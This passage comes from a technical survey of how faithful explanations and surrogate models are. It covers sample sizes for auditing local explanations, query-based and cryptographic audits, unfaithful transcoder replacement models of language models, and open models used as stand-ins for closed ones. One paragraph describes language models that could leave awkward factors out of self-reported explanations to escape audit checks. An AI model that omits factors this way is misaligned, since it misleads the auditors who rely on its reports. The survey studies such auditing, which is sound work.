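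A small ball avoids this but contains very little data. The surface of each sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so a patch a third as wide has only about 3^(1−d) of the area. According to the theorem, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. The table also shows how large a sample an auditor would need to expect 740 cases in a region with that share of the data.

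| Features | Largest share a more accurate explanation can cover | Sample with 740 cases in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 15 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 860 billion |

With 20 features, if all eight billion people on Earth applied for a loan, only about seven would fall in the region.

The example is artificial. With ten features, the outer sphere is less than three-millionths larger than the middle one, and few real models change their answer over such small distances. Real applicants also do not spread evenly in every direction, because features such as income and debt tend to be correlated. A surrogate with two cut-offs for the distance from the centre would match the classifier everywhere, so the difficulty is specific to linear rules on balls, which are roughly what gradient methods provide.

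Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that real explanations of images are just as local, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph would hardly predict the model's answer on another. This is plausible, but they did not measure the locality of any real method. They consider Anchors auditable on tables with few features, because it searches for large regions in such data.

### When explanations repeat

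Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, had studied a similar audit for explanations that recur word for word. They test explanations for consistency and sufficiency. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires other photographs with the same explanation to get the same label. Sufficiency requires every photograph that contains a zebra to get that label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree instead. Both are matters of degree, and a lack of sufficiency corresponds to the local loss.

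One of their examples, an income model explained by Anchors, shows how easy the check is when the region is explicit. For one person, a loose setting gave a box containing 7,438 of the test records, and the model gave 94.8% of them the same answer it gave for that person. A stricter setting for the same person gave a box with 1,690 records, of which 97.9% matched. Anyone with the records and the model's answers could repeat the count.

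The data needed in this framework grow with the number of distinct explanations. When a decision tree explains its own predictions, every explanation is perfectly faithful, but an auditor who doesn't know this must see at least two cases from each leaf. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases. If the leaves were equally common, the locality λ would be 1/2,048, so the two theories give the same rate. They differ when some explanations are rare, because Dasgupta and colleagues average over cases. An explanation that almost nobody receives hardly affects their result, but a single tiny region is enough to make λ tiny. An auditor who ignored a few such regions would often lose little.

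The check fails completely if no explanation repeats. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that two explanation methods can then look identical on every finite sample, although one is perfectly faithful and the other scores only 0.5. Their estimator credits repeated explanations for each match and gives unique ones no credit, so a method that highlighted every word of a film review scored 0 although its true score was 1. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its contributions add up to the model's output. On census data, however, its estimated consistency was 0.02 because the exact contributions almost never recurred. Rounding them raised the estimate to 0.95.

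High consistency also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is informative. A bank that told every refused applicant "your score was too low" would be perfectly consistent, since everyone who got that explanation was refused.

### Auditors with more access

All these difficulties come from waiting for cases to arrive. An auditor who can query the model can make up 740 applicants inside a region and test the rule on them, whether the region covers 5% of real applicants or one in a billion. GPT-6 Astra had this kind of access to the stroke models. But if the made-up cases are unrealistic, the result doesn't measure the local loss among real applicants.

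*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) queries the model at chosen inputs to find how far from a case its explanation holds. The method searches for the largest box around the case within which the surrogate's output stays within a set distance of the model's. It samples points inside a box, then tries a larger box if every point meets this limit and a smaller one if any point fails. If a share p of the box violates the limit, the chance that Q uniform samples all miss that share is at most e^(−Qp). With 1,000 samples, this bound is about 1 in 20,000 if 1% of the box violates the limit, but if only 0.01% does, the samples will probably miss it.

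In a synthetic test with ten features, where the correct half-width was 0.1, one version of the program returned 0.142 when limited to ten queries per box and 0.1 when limited to 10,000. On real data, LIME's explanations typically held over much larger boxes than SHAP's. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, also looked for boxes in which the surrogate matches the model, and found that misleading explanations had much smaller boxes. The size of the box is therefore useful to report alongside a score.

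Explanations can sometimes replace a large number of queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that an auditor can determine with one query whether a linear model uses a particular feature, such as postcode. The auditor submits an applicant and asks for the nearest hypothetical applicant who would get the opposite decision. In a linear model, the smallest change that reverses the decision is parallel to the weights, so if the two applicants have the same postcode, the model ignores postcode. But the result assumes that the provider answers truthfully, and an auditor who could rely on that could ask directly whether the model uses postcode.

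Cryptography can remove part of that assumption. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the bank first publishes a commitment, a string that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then sends each applicant a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. The bank and the applicant each supply part of the random number that generates LIME's samples, so the bank can't rerun LIME until it gets an explanation it prefers. If the bank also commits to LIME's settings, it can't adjust the kernel width for each case.

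For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the bank took up to about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant took about a tenth of a second to check it. The proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, but not that the resulting surrogate matches the model. A bank could still train a biased model whose LIME explanations don't reveal the bias.

A regulator with limited queries must also decide what to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied explanations in which language models report how much each factor mattered. If auditors check only the reported factors, an awkward factor can escape scrutiny by being left out. Reserving a small share of the queries for checks that do not depend on the report removes the incentive to omit factors, without requiring more queries. For bank letters, that would mean testing some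 factors that the letters never mention.

The model's owner could do much of the work of an audit. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that the owner usually has far more computing power than the auditor and wants the certificate, so the auditor can require the owner to help prove the result. The efficiency gain depends on any synthetic test inputs resembling real ones.

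### When only the score is published

Suppose a bank reports that its local explanations agree with its model on 92% of nearby cases. A refused applicant can check whether the rule in their own explanation leads to a refusal, but a match is little evidence that the rule agrees with the model on nearby cases.

To test the 92% figure, the applicant needs other people's decisions and must know which of those people count as nearby. Nobody outside the bank can tell who is nearby unless the bank states the region. If it does, a group that pools 2,000 random cases would have about 100 in a region that covers 5% of applicants, enough to estimate agreement to within about 14 percentage points. The group would have only about two cases in a region that covers 0.1% of applicants.

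Without revealing its model, the bank could publish the region, the share of applicants inside it and the number of held-out cases behind the score. Readers could then tell a score based on 5,000 applicants from one based on five, though they would still have to trust the figures unless a regulator could query the model.

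## Simplified copies of language models: same outputs, different mechanism

Someone who has a neural network's weights can replace some of its internal parts with simpler ones and study the resulting copy. This copy is also a surrogate, but it keeps the network's layers, so researchers read it as an account of the steps the network takes to reach its output. An agreement score measures only whether the copy's outputs match the network's, not whether both reach them by the same steps.

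### Brackets in familiar and unfamiliar patterns

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) examines simplified copies of small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The networks were almost always right, even on patterns of opening and closing that never occurred in training. On strings nested more than ten deep, they were right about 75% of the time.

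A transformer finds the earlier bracket through attention. It computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and a list called a key at each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. To see what attention is doing, researchers often plot only the few directions in which keys and queries vary most. Friedman and colleagues made the same simplification in a copy of the network, keeping only those directions in the second layer's keys and queries, and ran the copy.

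With only four dimensions left, the copy matched the original's predictions on nearly all strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly, the copy often made a different prediction. The researchers computed the directions from 1,000 training strings, so a direction that hardly varied in those strings was removed even if it mattered for other strings.

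Another simplification, which put all the attention on the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several, had the opposite fault. This copy matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so anyone who relied on it would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting. The difference may arise because ordinary attention becomes diluted. If the right bracket's score is 3 higher than the scores of n competitors, its share of the attention is 1/(1 + n·e⁻³), or 0.80 with five competitors and 0.50 with 20, whereas in the copy its share is always 1.

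The researchers also trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified copies again matched the original models less well on unfamiliar material, in this case other programming languages. The gap seemed largest where the network had to use one feature precisely, and smaller where several nearby clues pointed to the same character.

### Replacing parts with sparse features

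Each layer of a transformer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately using thousands of units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for units that are easier to read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, describe three tools:

- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the network's internal state at one point as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and ideally each stands for one recognisable thing, such as a city.
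- A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, also with only a few features active at a time.
- A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one.

A replacement model is a copy of the network with transcoders in place of its MLPs. Training a transcoder minimises

reconstruction error + λ × activity of the features

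The second term, the sparsity penalty, keeps the number of active features small so that people can read them. Neither term measures whether the transcoder computes its output the same way the MLP does.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes a state the network has already computed, so a poor set of features may be awkward to use but does not mislead anyone about the computation. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, and it can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the network's.

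### A feature the target does not have

Olah demonstrated this with a target that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two neurons per input do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it recovered the target's ReLU neurons almost perfectly. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned a feature that responded specifically to p and produced the whole output for it, although the target computes its output for p the same way as for any other input.

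A simplified version shows why the sparsity penalty favours this. Consider only the first three values, and suppose they are never negative. A faithful transcoder uses ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(x3). An unfaithful one could use these features instead:

- ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), which adds to all three outputs
- ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3), which adds to the first output, and matching features for the second and third.

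On p, the first feature equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). Its output is also correct whenever at most one of the three values is nonzero. If each value is nonzero in 5% of the random inputs, the unfaithful transcoder is exactly right on 99.3% of the training data, and it lowers the average number of active features from 0.29 to 0.19. If λ is large enough, that reduction outweighs the errors. Olah found that false features appeared when the amount of repetition times the penalty strength was high enough.

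The target and the unfaithful transcoder respond differently to a small change in the input. If x1 falls from 1 to 0.9 while the rest of p stays the same, the target's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder's becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian is a table of how small changes in each input affect each output. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the target's, which removed the false feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

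This is a partial remedy, because a transcoder could match the slopes with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real networks, where many features share the same neurons, and presents the whole note as preliminary.

Real transcoders match an MLP's slopes poorly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Nearly all of that alignment came from features that closely copied a single neuron, and the remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own.

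Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those were copies of neurons. A feature that disappears after retraining may still help to reconstruct the output, but it is weak evidence of what the network itself uses.

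### Two steps turned into one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network by hand so that they would know its true mechanism. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

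g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The output i is therefore 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every value in the network, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of the four inputs and produced both the intermediate values (e, f, g and h) and the final answer (i). A researcher who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the inputs determine i directly and that e, f, g and h have no effect on it.

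The penalty favours this shortcut because it needs fewer active features. When both pairs differ, a faithful account needs three: one for each pair and one for the conclusion. The shortcut needs only one. The usual penalty comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the work at the AI company Anthropic that introduced this kind of replacement model. Each feature costs

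λ × tanh(c × activation × combined size of its outputs)

where c is a constant. The combined size is the square root of the sum of squares over all the layers the feature writes to. Writing outputs of size 1 to two layers therefore gives a combined size of about 1.4, compared with a total of 2 for two separate features. The tanh function never exceeds 1, so a feature costs at most λ however many layers it writes to.

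Ordinary transcoders, which each cover a single layer, recovered the two-step mechanism. The second transcoder had to predict i from the second layer's input, and it learned to read e, f, g and h. Lange and colleagues suggest adding a separate penalty for each layer that a cross-layer feature writes to, but they had not tested this. A reader who tried a similar change on another model reported that it had little effect on how the active features were spread across layers.

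Nobody knows the true mechanism of a real language model, so the evidence there is less direct. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. We would expect this if the cross-layer transcoder's early features do work that the model does in later layers.

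The researchers also compared explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working with features for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had memorised the text. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and they got similar results with a made-up licence. This supports the ordinary transcoders' explanation, but the researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder's could be correct here.

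### Would new inputs reveal the wrong mechanism?

One reader of the Boolean study asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network gave different answers, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The reader cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that a copy can use the wrong mechanism and still never make such errors, just as repeated addition and long multiplication always give the same product.

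A one-step version of the network, written by hand, shows how little new inputs may reveal. It has four features, one for each choice of signs, and adds them up to get i:

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

This version gives the same i as the two-step network on all 16 inputs, and also whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and +1. In that range, the size of a − b, called s, and the size of c − d, called t, cannot exceed 2. Both versions then give ReLU(s + t − 3) if s and t are both at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Testing intermediate values would therefore reveal no difference, and even the slopes of i would match.

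The two versions can give different outputs outside that range. For example, with a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the two-step network gives i = 1 and the one-step version gives 0. The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained had different features from these four, so it might well fail on less extreme inputs.

The one-step version works just as well for predicting i when inputs are between −1 and +1, but it is a poor guide for editing the network or finding out whether the network computed an intermediate result. Testing copies on new inputs is still worthwhile, since it exposed the flaws in the four-dimensional copies of the bracket networks, but a copy may pass only because the tester did not find the inputs where it differs from the original.

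### Agreement of 50%, 98.7% and 100%

Reported agreement scores for replacement models vary widely, largely because the tests differ. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model. When the largest transcoder replaced every MLP, the copy's most likely next token (a word or part of one) matched the original's on 50% of general prompts.

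Two details of that test probably lowered the score. The researchers excluded prompts on which the original gave its top choice a probability of 80% or more, and confident predictions tend to be easier to match. If these made up 40% of a text and the copy matched 95% of them, agreement on the whole text would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 95%, or 68%. Errors also build up from layer to layer. The transcoder learned from the original's internal states, but in the copy its later layers receive states that its earlier layers have altered. However, the researchers also excluded prompts that the original got wrong, which may have raised the score.

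In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported much higher agreement, 98.7%, for the smallest of four models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. They studied how a language model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to update a stored memory, and answers questions from memory. Each prompt ended partway through a fixed format, so few next tokens were plausible. For the update decision, the model had to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Each of the three tasks had 50 prompts, so 98.7% agreement means the copy matched the original on 148 of 150.

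This score is weak evidence of how the copy behaves on general text. Freezing attention at the original's values would also raise the score, and in describing the test, the researchers don't specify whether they did this. The two studies used different models, transcoders and prompts, so we can't tell which copy is better by comparing their scores.

Mao and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion than the score supports. In the smallest model, they found no features that mattered for extracting facts or answering questions, and they concluded from the 98.7% score that a poor copy was not the reason. But a copy can produce the right token while missing the features that the original uses.

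Agreement of 100% is the least informative of the three. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original, record how far each transcoder reconstruction is from the MLP's true output, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze attention and the scaling of the network's internal states. For every MLP,

copy's output = reconstruction + (true output − reconstruction) = true output

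The copy now matches the original exactly on that prompt. It would match even if the transcoder had random weights or always output zero, because the error terms would make up the difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the features describe the original's mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues say that matching outputs do not guarantee this.

A better test is how much the copy relies on its error terms. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's words through features alone. For one prompt, this replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders that had the same total number of features. But the score measures influence inside the copy, so the Boolean shortcut, whose features account for all the influence on its output, would get a perfect score.

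Cross-layer transcoders also give shorter explanations, which can be an advantage or a warning sign. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. The ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction does occur in the original model, the shorter explanation is unfaithful.

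Copies can rank differently even on two scores that are both based on outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski made a simple copy by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and training a small correction. It reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, but the whole network's predictions stayed closer to the original's. Some of what the transcoders reproduced evidently had little effect on the model's behaviour.

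### A certificate for predictive loss

All these scores come from finite samples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer a guarantee that extends to new text from the same source in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026). They replace a model's internal state at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and leave the later layers unchanged. They measure performance by loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, so lower is better.

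They first run the autoencoder on separate text and collect every feature that appears. The copy may use only features from this pool. The guarantee rests on the inequality

original's loss ≤ copy's loss + reconstruction gap + Δ·η

The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss that the autoencoder causes, ignoring its sign. Δ is the largest difference possible, about 17 bits for Meta's Llama-3-8B, and η is the share of new texts that need a feature from outside the pool. The researchers estimate each term on held-out text and add margins from Hoeffding's inequality. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 texts, the result is

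6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits

The certificate counts as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

A stricter version of the certificate holds for every possible pool of the same size at once, so it needs a wider margin, as does an analyst who reports the best of fifty surrogates. The pool contains 130,700 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features, and the logarithm of the number of possible pools is about 2,549. Covering them all raises the bound from 7.92 to 13.74 bits. The researchers include this larger bound as a stress test; ordinary testing does not require it, because they fixed the pool before they drew the held-out texts.

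The table shows results for several layers of Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the smallest tested sample size at which the stricter certificate was informative.

| Layer | Same top choice as original | Copy's loss (bits) | Reconstruction gap (bits) | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.71 | 10.42 | never enough |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 6.84 | never enough |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 3.45 | 450,000 |
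| 24 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 2.61 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 2.56 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 0.92 | 10,000 |

Later layers were much easier to certify. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the error through the network and found that reconstructions at later layers were closer to the original and that the remaining layers amplified the error less. At layers 4 to 16, the loss and the gap were so large that no amount of further text could have produced an informative certificate.

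This pattern may not apply to other models. In GPT-2 Small, the certificates that used a fixed pool were nearly the same at every layer. The researchers kept only a fixed number of the strongest features at each position, even for autoencoders trained with a different rule, and this choice might explain some of the damage in Llama's early layers.

The certificate concerns predictive loss and is easy to pass. The copy at layer 20 passed even though its top choice matched the original's only 36% of the time. Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so two models can have the same loss but assign different probabilities to every other token. Testing the original directly on 10,000 texts gives a better bound on its loss (5.50 bits) than the certificate does, so going through the autoencoder is useful only for testing the copy.

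Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit "faithfulness" to preserving predictive behaviour. They do not claim to show anything about mechanism, and they leave open whether the features have a clear meaning or cause what they seem to cause.

### Changing the original

The most direct way to test a proposed mechanism is to interfere with it in the original network. In the Boolean network, stopping e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer will make i zero if the two-step account is correct, and will leave i unchanged if the one-step account is correct. This single intervention shows which account is correct, even though both give the same output on all 16 inputs.

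Barez and colleagues list three checks for a feature. Removing it should remove the behaviour it supposedly causes (necessity), activating it alone should produce that behaviour (sufficiency), and it should have no unrelated effects (specificity). The suppressed verb features in the licence example passed a necessity test.

Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on a larger scale. They removed one feature from the original model, measured how much another changed, and compared this with the influence their graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were useful but far from exact. The researchers also made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The explanations are therefore more reliable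 about a feature's immediate effects than about a long chain of steps.

The researchers used coarser tests for the individual cases they explained. They usually changed several related features together and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which biases the measured effect upward.

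A good intervention test needs a comparison. Mao and colleagues removed the ten features that seemed most important for a task, then removed ten random active features from the same layers. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, removing the chosen features changed the probability of the model's update decision by 0.26 more than removing the random ones did. For extracting facts, the difference was only 0.004. The researchers describe these as interventions on the replacement model, with attention frozen, so they are weaker evidence about the original model than interventions on the original would be.

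Removing features can have a small effect even when those features are relevant. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the difference for extracting facts was 0.22 when Mao and colleagues removed ten features and 0.36 when they removed 100, apparently because the work was spread over many features. A network may also have a backup that takes over when one feature is missing, in which case removing either alone would have no visible effect.

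Large effects can also mislead, because removing or amplifying a feature may put the network into a state that no text would produce, much as LIME queries a bank's model about people who could not exist. Another limitation is that the replacement model copies the original's attention without explaining it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked B because it had marked B as correct. The graph did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on where the model directed its attention.

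## Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Most users of a commercial language model can reach it only through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text and perhaps a few probabilities. They can't see the model's weights or internal states, so they can't build a replacement model from it. Many researchers instead study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope their findings also hold for the closed one.

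The open model is then the surrogate, but nobody has fitted it to the target. If it matches poorly, the researcher can only pick another. Choosing by agreement is especially tempting here because asking each candidate a few hundred questions is enough to show which one answers most like the target.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses Qwen-8B, a small open model, to explain answers from GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini writes an answer once, and the method then measures how the probability Qwen-8B assigns to that answer changes when parts of the prompt are removed. On 50 questions, the words it ranked highest matched the words people had marked as influential better than those from an earlier method that queried GPT-4o mini itself. But people's labels don't show which words GPT-4o mini relied on, and the paper does not directly compare the two models' attributions.

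### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Researchers at Meta made that comparison in *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026). They tested eleven models from four families: four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four of Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran five of the open models themselves, but used the three largest Llama models through an API and treated them as closed, although their weights are public.

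The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a question whose answer is true or false. For each prompt, the researchers computed the log-odds:

ℓ = log P("true") − log P("false")

An API that returns only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens is enough for this calculation. The APIs for the Claude and GPT-5 families return no token probabilities, so the researchers had to leave those models out.

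They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured the change:

attribution of a sentence = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without it)

If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "true" from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-odds fall from about 2.2 to 0.4, so the sentence's attribution is 1.8. A negative attribution means the sentence made "false" more likely.

Prediction agreement is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds across all prompts. Attribution agreement is the r² between their attributions across all 27,516 deletions. Unlike the R² used for fitted surrogates, r² is unaffected by differences in scale, so it would be 1 if one model's log-odds were always three times the other's. This is useful because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30, while those of the smallest Llama stay below 10.

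| Pairs of models | Prediction agreement: median (range) | Attribution agreement: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Open with open (10) | 0.650 (0.174–0.795) | 0.399 (0.089–0.561) |
| Open with closed (30) | 0.669 (0.097–0.845) | 0.404 (0.031–0.555) |
| All (55) | 0.718 (0.097–0.956) | 0.451 (0.031–0.826) |

Attribution agreement was lower than prediction agreement for every pair. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. The researchers ran every model five more times and calculated that if this variation were the only source of disagreement, attribution agreement would be at least 0.913 for every pair.

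Part of the 0.451 agreement also doesn't depend on what the sentences say. The researchers shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in prompts where the models had given the same answers. Agreement was still 0.175, because deleting the question pushes any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, agreement was 0.404 without shuffling and only 0.017 with it, so the 0.404 is a cleaner measure of whether two models respond to the same evidence.

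### Family is a poor guide

A model's closest relatives are sometimes, but not always, its best surrogates. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters had the highest agreement on both predictions (0.956) and attributions (0.826). But one of them agreed with GPT-4o on predictions slightly more (0.852) than GPT-4.1 did (0.838), and the smallest Qwen agreed poorly with every model, including the larger Qwens.

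Across all pairs, median prediction agreement was 0.710 within families and 0.726 between them. Attribution agreement was only a little higher within families, at 0.489 compared with 0.439.

*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compared three sizes of Llama 2 trained to classify pairs of sentences. On one task, the models' accuracy ranged only from 85.5% to 91.1%, but LIME and SHAP generally ranked different words as most important for each model. Some of that difference may be noise, since LIME's results vary from run to run.

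### How much of the agreement is the right answer?

Two competent models will usually both lean towards "true" when the answer is true and towards "false" when it is false, and this alone can produce high prediction agreement. Suppose each model's log-odds average +2 on questions whose answer is true and −2 on an equal number whose answer is false. Within each group, each model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with the other model's. Then r² is 0 within either group, but over all the questions the correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so r² is 0.64.

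Attributions don't get this boost. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so any constant lean towards the right answer cancels out.

The data show the same effect. Prediction agreement between the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o was 0.66 on all the questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answer classes. The next table gives medians over all 55 pairs.

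| Questions included | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models correct | 0.883 | 0.586 |
| Both correct, answer is true | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both correct, answer is false | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears within one answer class. Among questions that both models get right, the gap reverses, but only when the two classes are analyzed separately. When the classes are pooled, the correct answers form two widely separated clusters and prediction agreement rises to 0.883.

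The reversal comes partly from how the researchers selected the questions. Keeping only correct answers within one class removes every question where either model favored the wrong answer. The remaining log-odds vary less, which usually lowers a correlation. The figures near 0.2 therefore don't show that models' reasons are more alike than their answers.

They do weaken the simple claim that models agree on answers but disagree on reasons, because the two scores aren't on a common scale. Attribution agreement is still low, though. The median for pairs of an open and a closed model is 0.404, which means a rescaled copy of the open model's attributions would miss about 60% of the variation in the closed model's.

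Prediction agreement was still useful for choosing between surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution agreement was 0.94, so pairs with more similar answers also tended to have more similar attributions. Ten of those pairs include the smallest Qwen, which scored poorly on both measures and probably raised the correlation. A researcher could reasonably use prediction agreement to make a shortlist, but not to decide whether the best model on it is good enough.

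### Shared attention, different effects

Researchers with access to a model's internals often look at which parts of the prompt receive the most attention. Attention was very similar across the five open models. When it was averaged over all layers, median agreement was 0.904, and even the smallest Qwen model attended to much the same text as the larger Qwen models.

This similarity was almost useless for predicting which answer a sentence supported. One open model's attention predicted another's attributions with a median r² of 0.005, partly because attention can't be negative and so can't distinguish a sentence that supports "true" from one that supports "false". Attention better predicted the size of the effect, with an r² of 0.20 over all segments and about 0.13 for sentences in the passage.

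The internal states show where the models differ. A model computes its log-odds by projecting its final internal state onto a fixed direction, which we can call v. If deleting a sentence changes that state by Δz, then

attribution = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them)

Deleting a sentence from the passage tended to move two open models' states by related distances (agreement of 0.599 on the length of the change), but the share of that movement that affected the answer differed (agreement of only 0.137 on the cosine).

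The results in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) are compatible with this, although they may seem to contradict it. Maiorca and colleagues measured how much attention each token received in 67 open models and found an average rank correlation of 0.87 between each model and the consensus of the others. In one small Qwen model, attention also had a rank correlation of 0.635 with a token's influence on the outputs. But their measure of influence has no sign and adds up effects on every later prediction, so a token can have a large influence without favouring "true" over "false".

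They also proved that two smooth models with similar next-token predictions must respond similarly to small changes in the input. A version with one input shows why. Suppose two functions differ by at most δ near a point, and the slope of each changes at a rate of at most L. Comparing them a distance r on either side of the point gives

difference in slopes ≤ δ/r + L·r

This bound is smallest when r = √(δ/L), where it equals 2√(δL). With L = 8 and δ = 0.02, the slopes can differ by up to 0.8. Bringing the functions a hundred times closer, to δ = 0.0002, reduces the bound only tenfold, to 0.08. Close predictions therefore guarantee similar responses, but the predictions may have to be extremely close. The theorem also concerns the whole distribution over next tokens and small changes to the input, whereas the BoolQ test compares two labels and deletes whole sentences.

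### Other tasks and other changes to the prompt

The Meta researchers repeated the tests on three more benchmarks. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two options fills a blank. In ANLI, it decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, over three rounds of increasing difficulty. RACE has reading questions with four options. The researchers also repeated the BoolQ test, deleting single words instead of sentences.

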